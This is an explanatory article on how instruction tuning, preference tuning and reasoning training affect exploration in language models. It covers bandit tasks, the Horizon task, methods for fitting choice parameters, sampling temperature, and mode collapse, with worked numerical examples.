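# How instruction tuning and reasoning training change the way language models explore

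## What does it mean for a language model to explore?

Exploration means choosing an option in order to learn about it, while exploitation means choosing the option that looks best so far. Anyone who chooses repeatedly among options they don't fully know has to balance the two, and researchers have worked on this problem since the 1930s. Language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, face it too, now that people use them as agents to search, run code and test hypotheses over many steps. How a model balances exploration and exploitation depends partly on how its developers trained it.

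### Two slot machines

Suppose a language model is playing two slot machines, and its prompt contains the results so far. It has pulled machine A three times, averaging 55 points, and machine B once, scoring 52. Which should it pull next?

Which machine to choose depends on how many pulls remain. Suppose A's true average is 55, while B's, given its single result so far, is equally likely to be 40 or 64, and one more pull would settle which. With one pull left, A is the better choice because B's expected payoff is only 52 and there are no later pulls in which to use what the player learns. With six left, staying with A earns an expected 330. Trying B gives up 3 points in expectation on the first pull, but half the time B turns out to average 64 and the player can stay with it for the other five pulls. Otherwise, the player returns to A. The expected total is 52 + 5 × 59.5 = 349.5, so B is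 the better choice despite its lower expected payoff on the first pull.

Psychologists call the number of remaining choices the horizon. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for people with almost this layout. Participants make four compulsory pulls, sometimes three on one option and one on the other, and then get either one free choice or six.

Such a set-up is called a bandit task, after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine, and each option is called an arm. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes bandits as a framework for making "decisions over time under uncertainty". In the basic version, the player sees only the payoff of the arm it pulled, so a player that gives up on B after one poor result never finds out whether it was wrong.

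The usual score is regret, which *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) defines as the amount lost by not playing the best arm at every step. In the notation of Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, the regret after T pulls is

R_T = Tμ* − E[μ_{a_1} + μ_{a_2} + … + μ_{a_T}]

where μ* is the true average payoff of the best arm, μ_{a_t} is that of the arm pulled at step t, and E means the expected value. If B is really worth 64, six pulls of A cost 54 points of regret. If B is worth 40, a player who tries it once and goes back to A has a regret of 15. The experimenter can compute these figures and the player can't, since they use the true averages. Regret is also a measure of results only. A player can score well by exploring sensibly or by happening to like the better machine from the start.

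### Random and directed exploration

There are two quite different ways for a player to end up pulling B.

In random exploration, the player tries other options because its choices are noisy, regardless of what it knows about those options. For example, it might pull the machine with the higher average nine times in ten and the other machine the rest of the time. In directed exploration, the player prefers an option because its value is uncertain. A simple way to do this is to add a bonus to each machine's average that shrinks with each pull of that machine, such as 6 points divided by the number of pulls. A then scores 55 + 2 = 57 and B scores 52 + 6 = 58, so the player pulls B. If that pull gives 50 points, B's average drops to 51 and its bonus to 3, so the player goes back to A.

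One pull of B can't show which rule the player is following, but changing the record of past pulls can. Suppose the player had pulled B forty times for the same average of 52. Under the noisy rule, the player would still pick B one time in ten, though there is almost nothing left to learn from it. Under the directed rule, B would now get a bonus of 0.15, and the player would not pick it. Researchers use this logic when they fit separate parameters to recorded choices, one for noise and another for how strongly uncertainty attracts the player.

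Luo and colleagues point out that random exploration takes little computation and keeps a player from getting stuck on a familiar but inferior option. But it wastes pulls on machines the player already knows are bad. It is also hard for an observer to distinguish from error, because a player that misreads the record switches machines too.

### The stages of training

Developers train language models in stages, and the terms "base", "instruction-tuned" and "reasoning-trained" refer, roughly, to where a model left the line.

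Training starts with **text prediction**. Using an enormous quantity of text, it adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give more probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text but isn't trained specifically to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A base model can still play the slot machines if the experimenter lays out the record so that the natural next token is the name of a machine.

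**Supervised fine-tuning** continues training on prompts paired with good responses. The training objective hardly changes, since training still raises the probability of each next token in the example. But the examples are now answers to prompts, so the model learns to answer.

**Preference tuning** trains a model on comparisons between responses. People, or another model in their place, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar effect but trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style, with a smaller gain in ability. An instruction-tuned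 model is one that has been through supervised fine-tuning and usually preference tuning as well.

**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks**, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is reasoning training and uses no worked examples. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. The attempts typically include a thinking trace, the text a model writes for itself before its answer. This training matters for exploration because, unlike in fine-tuning, the model learns from its own attempts and can in principle pick up a tactic that no example contained.

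Developers don't always follow the sequence. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of this kind of training, Verma (2026) notes that they often skip preference tuning when a program can check the answers. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made reasoning training famous, went through two rounds, each with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

### Why the labels overlap

Many released models don't divide neatly into instruction-tuned models that stopped before reinforcement learning and reasoning models that went on to it. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published every stage of training. The table follows the accounts in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026).

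| Released model | Training after the base model |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Base | None |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Fine-tuning on thinking traces, fine-tuning on direct answers, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Think | Fine-tuning on thinking traces, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RLVR only |

The Instruct model has been through every kind of training that the Think model has, plus one more round. The two differ in the content of their examples and the amount of reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, by Morrison and colleagues' count, the 32-billion-parameter Think model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens and its Instruct counterpart on about 564 million, a ratio of 33 to 1. Even the base model has seen instruction data and thinking traces, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put them into the later part of its text-prediction training.

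Olmo is not the only example. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the Instruct and Thinking versions of Mellum 2 both finish with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has thinking and non-thinking modes that the user can switch between, so both labels refer to the same weights.

A difference in exploration between an "instruct" model and a "thinking" model could come from more reinforcement learning, different training examples, or the reasoning trace itself. Some comparisons are cleaner. Olmo 3 RL-Zero differs from Olmo 3 Base only in its reinforcement learning. Switching one model's thinking mode on and off keeps the weights fixed and changes only whether the model writes before choosing. Most published comparisons are less controlled than these, so it helps to check which training stages differ in each.

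### Three places where exploration can happen

Exploration in language models can mean variety in the text a model produces, the choices it makes during use, or the attempts it makes during training. Training can increase one of these while reducing another.

**Sampled text.** When a model is given the same prompt a hundred times, its outputs can vary. *Beyond One Output* (2026) calls the amount of variation within-input diversity. The model gets no feedback, and no output affects the next. Comparing the outputs can reveal mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical answers.

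**Choices during use.** The model acts, sees the result and acts again, as with the slot machines. Its weights stay fixed, so it can keep what it learns only in the text of its prompt. Outside bandit tasks, the equivalent of directed exploration is information-seeking, which means taking an action for what it will reveal, such as a second search query, a test run or an experiment.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts during training, and the results change its weights. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the two correct attempts score +1 and the two wrong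 ones −1. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all four fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Verma notes that reinforcement learning can't reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

That limit becomes more severe as tasks get longer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. If a solution has twenty steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the whole solution will be right about 1% of the time, and a group of eight attempts will contain no correct solution about 90% of the time.

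Verma describes a search agent that helps show how a model can vary its text without seeking more information. Its developers fine-tuned a model on thousands of traces in which people searched, found too little, searched again with a better query and only then answered. The model learned to write tidy queries and confident answers, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. If that agent were run a hundred times on the same question with ordinary sampling, its queries and answers would differ in wording, so a count of distinct texts would show variety. But if every run stopped after one search, the agent still wouldn't be seeking more information, because poor results would never have led it to search again.

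The three do affect one another. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that appears in the model's sampled attempts, so it depends on variety among them. If one attempt in fifty happens to include a second search, and second searches lead to correct answers, training can make the second search a habit. Random sampling during training would then have produced an agent that seeks information on purpose.

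### Why temperature is not an exploration strategy

The obvious way to make a model more adventurous is to raise its sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities when text is generated. A model gives each possible next token v a raw score z_v, and its probability at temperature τ is

P(v) = exp(z_v/τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model must reply with the single token A or B, and A's score is 3 points higher. At a temperature of 1 it picks B about 5% of the time. At 2 it picks B about 18% of the time, and at 0.5 hardly ever.

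So in this simple case, temperature can produce random exploration but nothing more. Dividing every score by the same positive number never changes their order, so if A has the higher score, B won't become the more likely choice at any temperature. The effect of temperature also doesn't depend on past results, except through the scores. For the same scores, raising it makes B more likely by the same amount whether B is untried or has paid badly forty times.

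The link between temperature and choice is weaker still in longer replies, because temperature acts on individual tokens while the model expresses its choice through a whole sequence. "I'll stay with A" and "Machine A again, please" are different texts but the same choice. Gurjar and colleagues raise this objection more generally: a sequence sampled at high temperature may differ only in wording, or may be too garbled to be a valid action. Reasoning makes the link less direct. With reasoning off, the models in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) answer with a single token, so temperature applies directly to the choice. With reasoning on, they first write many tokens, which may have nearly settled the answer by the time they give it. Temperature then varies the reasoning, and the choice changes only if that reasoning leads to a different answer.

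Directed exploration needs no randomness. At a temperature of zero, a model always produces its most likely token, so it writes the same reply to the same record every time. If it replies B whenever B is the machine it has the least information about and there are pulls left in which to use the result, the model is exploring, and more effectively than it would with any amount of added randomness.

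## How is exploration measured and turned into parameters?

Researchers distinguish random from directed exploration either by designing a game in which the two lead to different choices or by fitting a formula with a separate term for each to a long record of play. Psychologists developed both methods for people, and researchers have since applied them to language models. According to *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025), three small games are especially common: the ordinary two-armed bandit, the restless bandit (whose payoffs drift during play), and the Horizon task.

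### The Horizon task

The test with four compulsory pulls followed by one or six free choices comes from *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014). In the version Luo and colleagues describe, each machine gives between 1 and 100 points, with a standard deviation of 8 around its average. One machine averages 40 or 60 points, and the other's average differs by between 4 and 30.

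The compulsory pulls control how much the player knows about each machine. In an unequal-information game, the player sees one payoff from one machine and three from the other. In an equal-information game, the player sees two from each. People who choose freely mostly pull the machine that has paid well, so the machine they know least about is usually also the one that looks worse. With compulsory pulls, the experimenter decides which machine stays unfamiliar, so it can just as easily be the one that looks better.

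Researchers then analyze only the first free choice, because at that point players with one choice left and players with six have seen the same kind of record and differ only in how many choices remain.

In unequal-information games, the experimenter measures directed exploration by how often the player picks the machine seen only once. In equal-information games, neither machine offers more information than the other, so a player who picks the one with the lower average is presumably choosing noisily, and the experimenter measures random exploration by how often this happens. For both measures, the experimenter checks whether the rate is higher when the player has six choices left.

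If a player picks the less familiar machine in 45% of short games and 60% of long ones, only the 15-point rise counts as directed exploration. If the same player picks the lower-paying machine in 15% of short equal-information games and 25% of long equal-information games, the 10-point rise counts as random exploration.

The short games serve as a baseline because new information has no use when only one choice is left. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that some people like or avoid the unknown in general. Some also choose erratically at all times. These habits show up in the short games too, so the subtraction removes them. An ordinary bandit has no such baseline, so a language model that always picked whichever machine it had pulled less often would look like a strong directed explorer. On the Horizon task it would score zero, because it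 would do the same thing with one choice left as with six.

People do adjust to the horizon. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, found that both measures rose in the longer games among 65 students, and Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 1,392 people. Both groups also express the result as parameters, by assuming that the player compares the machines using

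ΔR + A·ΔI + b + noise

where ΔR is the difference in average payoff so far, ΔI records which machine would give more information, and b is a preference for one side of the screen. A is an information bonus in points. If A is 8, the player treats the machine seen once as though it had averaged 8 points more than it did.

### From payoffs to choice probabilities

In most bandit tasks the player chooses its own opening pulls, so its information depends on its earlier choices. The researcher has to reconstruct what information the player had at each step. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard method from psychology.

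It starts with a Kalman filter, a rule for updating an estimate as noisy measurements arrive. For each arm, the filter keeps an estimated value Q and an uncertainty S, which is the standard deviation of the belief about the arm's true average. When an arm pays r, the update is

κ = S² / (S² + σ²)

new Q = Q + κ(r − Q)

new S² = (1 − κ)S²

where σ² is the variance of the payoffs. The weight κ is large when the player knows little about the arm, so early payoffs move the estimate most.

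In Zhang and colleagues' two-armed game, each arm begins with Q = 0 and S = 10, and σ² is 10. If the first pull of an arm gives a reward of 12, κ is 100/110, or 0.91, so Q rises to 10.9 and S falls to 3.0. If a second pull of the same arm gives 8, κ is only 0.48, so Q falls to 9.5 and S to 2.2. The unpulled arm stays at Q = 0 and S = 10. In a restless bandit, S grows for any arm the player doesn't pull, because its reward may have drifted.

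The next step turns Q and S into a probability of choosing arm k:

P(k) = exp(β[Q_k + φS_k + ρ·repeat_k]) / Σ_j exp(β[Q_j + φS_j + ρ·repeat_j])

Here repeat is 1 for the arm the player chose last time and 0 for the others. The uncertainty bonus φ adds value to arms the player knows less about, and ρ adds value to the last arm chosen, regardless of its reward. The inverse temperature β controls how reliably the player picks the arm with the highest total. At β = 0 the player is equally likely to pick any arm, and as β grows the player picks the arm with the highest total nearly every time.

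This is the same softmax formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities, with β in place of 1/τ. But a user sets τ to generate text, while a researcher computes β afterwards to describe choices already made. β also depends on the units of the payoffs. If an experimenter recorded the same winnings in cents instead of dollars, β would fall by a factor of 100 with no change in behavior, so β values can't be compared directly between studies that use different payoff scales.

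Researchers fit the formula by finding the values of β, φ and ρ that make the recorded choices most probable. Zhang and colleagues fit it to groups of players, assuming that the players' parameters vary around a group average. For a language model, each "player" is a separate run of the same model.

Parameter estimates depend on which terms the model includes. A player who tends to repeat its last choice stays with the arm it knows best, which looks very much like a dislike of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues fitted the choices of 31 people playing a restless four-armed bandit, first without the repetition term ρ and then with it, and the estimate of φ rose from 0.16 to 0.88. A φ from a study that leaves out repetition may therefore be too low.

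### Two agents who look alike

Suppose arm A has Q = 12 and S = 2, while arm B has Q = 10 and S = 5. Two agents choose between these arms, and neither tends to repeat its choices. The first has β = 0.2 and φ = 0, so its choices are noisy and unaffected by uncertainty. The second has β = 2 and φ = 0.6, so it is ten times as sensitive to differences in score and gives uncertain arms a bonus.

| | Noisy agent (β = 0.2, φ = 0) | Uncertainty-seeking agent (β = 2, φ = 0.6) |
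|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 12 | 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 13.2 |
| Score of B | 10 | 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 13.0 |
| β × (B − A) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Chance of choosing B | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of choosing B if S is equal | 40% | 2% |

An observer could not tell the agents apart from this choice alone, however often they faced it. If both arms have the same S, the bonuses cancel, leaving a two-point gap in A's favor. The second agent's high β then makes it choose A almost every time. The first agent doesn't use S, so its choices stay the same. If B's uncertainty instead rose from 5 to 6, the second agent would choose B 69% of the time, while the first would still choose it 40% of the time.

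So an experiment can separate β and φ only if uncertainty and value vary somewhat independently across rounds. If the better arm is also the better-known one on almost every round, many combinations of β and φ fit the choices about equally well.

### Noise that fades with experience

The softmax formula applies the same β to the first pull and the hundredth. A sensible player would presumably be noisier early on, when it knows little. The psychologist Samuel Gershman proposed a formula that allows for this, which Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras (2018), in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, used in a study of 116 people. In Zhang and colleagues' notation it is

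P(choose arm 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. V is the difference in estimated value, Q₁ − Q₂. RU, the relative uncertainty, is S₁ − S₂. TU, the total uncertainty, is the square root of S₁² + S₂². Statisticians call a model of this form a probit regression.

Like φ, the weight w₂ makes the player favor the arm it knows less about. The weight w₃ captures noise that depends on how much the player knows overall. In the example above, V is 2 and TU is 5.4, so V/TU is 0.37. With w₃ = 1 and the other weights at zero, the player picks A about 64% of the time. If S were 1 for both arms, V/TU would be 1.41, and the same two-point lead would make the player pick A 92% of the time.

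On a graph of choices against V, a preference for uncertainty shifts the curve sideways, while total uncertainty makes it flatter. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras tested this by labelling each arm "safe", with a fixed payoff, or "risky", with a variable one. Pairing a safe arm with a risky one shifted the curve without significantly changing its slope. The slope differed between pairs of risky arms and pairs of safe arms, but the curve's position did not differ significantly.

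They use "random exploration" only for noise that grows with total uncertainty, so a player whose choices are equally noisy at every stage doesn't count as exploring randomly. Zhang and colleagues use the term for anything that lowers β.

Known algorithms are special cases of the probit formula. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* explains that setting w₃ = 0 gives an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. Setting w₂ = 0 gives Thompson sampling, in which the player draws a random plausible value for each arm and picks the highest. Setting both to zero leaves only ordinary noise.

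QCARE, short for Quantal Choice with Adaptive Reduction of Exploration, measures how quickly the noise fades. Ding, Feng and Rong (2022), in *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*, give each arm the score

θ = μ̂ + ε / (k + 1)^α

where μ̂ is roughly the arm's average payoff so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, k is the number of times the player has pulled it, and ε is a fresh random draw from a standard normal distribution. The player picks the arm with the highest score. After 99 pulls of an arm, the noise has shrunk to 40% of its original size if α is 0.2, to 10% if α is 0.5 and to 1% if α is 1.

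At α = 0.5, QCARE is a form of Thompson sampling, and Ding and colleagues prove that regret then grows most slowly as the game becomes infinitely long. Regret gets gradually worse as α falls below 0.5, because the player keeps sampling inferior arms for too long. Long-run regret gets sharply worse when α rises above 0.5, because the player can settle on the wrong arm after a few unlucky pulls. In a simulation with arms that gave a reward 60% and 40% of the time, about 15% of players with α = 2 got stuck on the inferior arm. In games of realistic length, though, the best α is generally above 0.5, because there is less time to benefit from exploring. A fitted α of 0.6 in a hundred-round game therefore doesn't prove that the player explored too little.

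QCARE doesn't distinguish directed from random exploration. If two arms have the same μ̂, it gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, even if the player has pulled one twice and the other fifty times. A player who reliably chose the less familiar arm would break the formula's assumptions, but the fit would still produce an α.

### How the estimates can mislead

The usual safeguard is parameter recovery. The researcher simulates the choices of players with known parameters, fits the formula to those choices and checks whether the estimates match the original values. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 players over 300 rounds, using parameter values typical of people. The average β was 0.168 originally and 0.171 after fitting, and the average φ was 0.879 originally and 0.872 after fitting.

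Group averages are easier to recover than individual values. When Ding and colleagues simulated players with α = 0.2 for 100 rounds, the average estimate was close to 0.2, but one player in ten had an estimate below 0.014 or above 0.4. With 10,000 rounds, nine in ten estimates fell between 0.19 and 0.21. Recovery can also reveal a consistent bias, as when Wang and Wilson found that their method underestimated one kind of noise by about a third.

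Parameters that can be recovered at typical human values may not be recoverable at other values. φ is especially hard to estimate when β is near zero, because the formula contains φ only in the product βφ. If β is 0.01 and two arms have equal Q but one has an S 3 points higher, raising φ from 0 to 5 moves the chance of choosing that arm from 50% to 54%. That difference would be hard to detect even in a long series of choices.

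The opposite problem arises when a player almost always chooses the highest-scoring arm. Every increase in β then makes the recorded choices slightly more probable, so the estimate rises until it reaches the limit the researcher set. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), for example, capped β at 5 and got estimates above 4.98 in almost every condition. Players with estimates this close to the limit may still differ, but the estimates can't be used to tell them apart.

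Recovery also assumes that the player follows the formula, but the fit returns numbers even if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ε-greedy, an algorithm that picks a random arm with probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average so far. It has no uncertainty bonus. They had it play a two-armed bandit for 300 rounds at different values of ε and fitted the softmax formula to its choices. The last column multiplies their two estimates.

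| ε | Fitted β | Fitted φ | β × φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.703 | 3.3 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | −4.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.082 | −4.0 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | −0.7 | −0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.037 | 4.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 27.1 | 0.32 |

The algorithm neither avoids nor seeks uncertainty, but the estimates of φ make it appear to avoid uncertainty at ε = 0.1 and seek it strongly at ε = 0.9. The last estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so φ appears to be more than twelve standard deviations above zero, and the usual error bars don't show that the estimate is misleading.

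That 27 is so large mostly because β is tiny. The predicted choices depend on the product βφ, which is smaller in magnitude at ε = 0.9 than at ε = 0.1. But a small β doesn't explain why the sign changes, which has to come from the mismatch between the algorithm and the formula. A likely reason for the negative values is that a mostly greedy player rarely goes back to the arm with the lower average, which is also the arm it has pulled least. The formula can fit some of this tendency to stay with the other arm as an aversion to uncertainty.

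Zhang and colleagues present the test as evidence that the parameters remain meaningful for players that don't follow the formula, because β and ρ generally fall as ε rises. This interpretation is reasonable for β, which tracks the real increase in noise, but it is hard to extend to φ.

Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They fitted the formula to a UCB algorithm, which has a built-in uncertainty bonus. φ was 1.4 in a stationary two-armed game, as expected, but about −10 in the restless four-armed game. This is probably because this version of UCB counts every pull since the start, so it treats an arm it pulled often long ago as well known, while the Kalman filter treats that arm as uncertain again. The algorithm still favored arms that were uncertain by its own estimate. A language model that treated drifting payoffs as fixed could get a negative φ in the same way.

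Zhang and colleagues call their method a projection, meaning that it finds the values of β, φ and ρ that best match the player's choices, without assuming that the player computes anything similar. When the player doesn't follow the fitted model, rankings may be more reliable than absolute values. Ding and colleagues fitted QCARE to three kinds of simulated player that did not follow the model, and the average α still increased with the true rate at which exploration faded.

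Another useful check is how well a formula predicts choices it wasn't fitted to. On the human data from the two-armed game, the softmax formula with β alone gave the actual choice a typical probability of 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding φ and ρ raised this to 72%, and the probit formula also reached 72%. These two formulas account for noise differently but predict about equally well, so good prediction doesn't show that either account is right.

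### What "random" means at temperature zero

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran the Horizon task on language models at a sampling temperature of zero, where the same record always gets the same answer. They still reported a score for random exploration, which is possible because the fitted noise covers every choice the formula fails to predict, whatever the cause.

A player might pick machine A unless the last payoff was an odd number, and then pick B. The record fully determines each choice, but a formula that contains only Q, S and repetition has no term for odd numbers, so the choices look random and the estimate of β is near zero. A language model could follow less obvious rules of this kind, based on the order of the machines in the prompt or the wording of the record. Such rules can still lead it to try other machines, and so partly serve the purpose of exploration,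 without any randomness.

Wang and Wilson call this deterministic noise and found a way to estimate it in people. Without telling the participants, they repeated each game several minutes later with the same compulsory pulls and payoffs. A player's two choices should never differ if the record fully determines them, but should differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs if the player picks the lower-paying machine 20% of the time by chance.

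People fell between the two. Wang and Wilson estimate that the record determined at least 14% of the variability, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. Up to 86% may therefore be random, but that figure also includes the effects of anything else that differed between the two occasions, such as where the person was looking or what they remembered of earlier games. A language model at temperature zero would make the same choice both times, so all of its apparent noise would be deterministic.

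In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo and colleagues tested whether people only seem noisier in long games because the usual formula is too simple. If so, a more flexible model should find the missing pattern and predict long games nearly as well as short ones. They trained several kinds of neural network on 169,376 games. The networks fitted the choices considerably better than the standard formula, but the gap in accuracy between short and long games barely changed. The standard formula, fitted to each person, had an accuracy of 80% in short games and 74% in long ones. Networks given each player's identity had accuracies of 82% and 76%.

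The gap was present in each person's first game and remained when the networks could also use information from earlier games. Within long games, choices became more predictable as the remaining pulls ran out, as one would expect if people were varying their choices to explore. But the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, a network can find patterns only in what the experimenters recorded, which did not include eye movements, attention or boredom.

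Language models are easier to test in this respect because an experimenter can send the same record a thousand times and count the answers. If the answer is a single token and the developer makes the probabilities available, the experimenter can instead read the probability of each choice directly. Both methods measure the randomness in a model's choices without fitting a β.

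## Why do models give less varied output after instruction and preference tuning?

Instruction-tuned models usually give less varied answers than the base models they come from, an effect called mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tuned model that was asked for a joke about coffee five separate times and told the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. Part of the cause is the objective of preference tuning, which would narrow a model's answers even if training worked perfectly. The training data also contributes, through raters' preferences and the source of the example answers.

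### What perfect preference tuning would produce

In RLHF, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before this stage, so that the text stays coherent. Training then tries to maximize

E[R(y)] − η · KL(π‖π_ref)

where R(y) is the reward for answer y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The weight η sets how much each departure costs.

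GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the model that would result if training solved this problem perfectly. It is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/η) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to get R(y) = η log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + η log Z, and put that into the objective. The reference terms cancel, leaving η log Z − η · KL(π‖π*). The first part doesn't depend on the trained model and the divergence can't be negative, so the best the model can do is match π*. DPO has the same optimum.

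For any two answers, Z cancels too:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/η)

Suppose the reference model gives two good answers the same probability, but one earns 0.1 more reward. The outcome depends heavily on η.

| η | How many times likelier the higher-reward answer becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting for η. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range for RLHF and DPO at 0.01 to 0.1, which is still low enough to turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. In the paper's example, 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. The standard reward model turns those 4-to-1 odds into a reward gap of log 4, and dividing that gap by η = 0.1 raises the odds to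 the tenth power. If the reference model has no preference, the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. At η = 0.01, even a 52/48 split among raters would lead the model to give the majority's answer 99.97% of the time.

### Equally good answers

Rewards for checkable tasks are often all or nothing, so every correct answer gets the same reward. For two correct answers, the exponential is then exp(0) = 1, and the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the ideal trained model, whatever the value of η. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a collapsed optimum because the rarer answer remains rarer, although the objective hasn't made the imbalance worse.

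In practice, training can make the loss of variety worse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. An ideal solution would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the probabilities change along the way. In a simplified model of training without a penalty, the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

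d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Say a model gives correct answer A half the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But A's term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A pulls ahead even though it is no better.

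The resulting collapse, which Sinha and colleagues call inevitable, is certain only in the long run. As wrong answers disappear, the advantages shrink towards zero and the drift slows, so training may stop well before one answer dominates. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also counteracts the drift, though only weakly if η is small.

The problem lies partly in the objective, so changing the objective can help. GX-Chen and colleagues add a small reward to good answers that the reference model rarely gives. For an answer 15 times rarer than the most common good one, the added reward is η × log 15, or 0.027 at η = 0.01, which is just enough to make the two equally likely at the optimum. With this change, the model learned to give both answers about equally often in many runs of the "1 or 2" test. In a test on open-ended chat, the best version averaged 4.6 functionally distinct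 answers, compared with 4.0 both before training and after ordinary GRPO. But it still scored lower than the model before training on a measure of how much answers differ in meaning.

Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that keeps answers likely under the reference model and one that rewards variety. This works like a temperature applied to whole answers. When they asked a DPO-tuned model for stories about a doctor, the doctor was often called Dr. Amelia. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature to 1.4 produced other names but also many non-words. Their method also varied the names, with far less damage to the text.

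### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far the reward has been a fair measure of quality. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that it isn't, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. The paper calls this typicality bias and models the reward as

R(y) = u(y) + λ log π_ref(y)

where u(y) is the answer's real usefulness and λ is the weight that raters give to familiarity. The reference model's probability serves as the measure of familiarity, since a model trained on a huge quantity of text gives high probability to conventional writing. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal model gives

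π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + λ/η) · exp(u(y)/η)

If λ is above zero, the exponent is above 1, and equally useful answers no longer keep their original ratio. With λ = 0.4 and η = 0.1, the exponent is 5. Two equally useful jokes that the reference model produces 60% and 40% of the time would end up at about 88% and 12%, because (60/40)⁵ is about 7.6. The effect is the same as lowering the temperature, and it is strongest for requests for things like jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good.

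To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness score. The researchers measured how typical each answer was with two base models, then checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimates of λ were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

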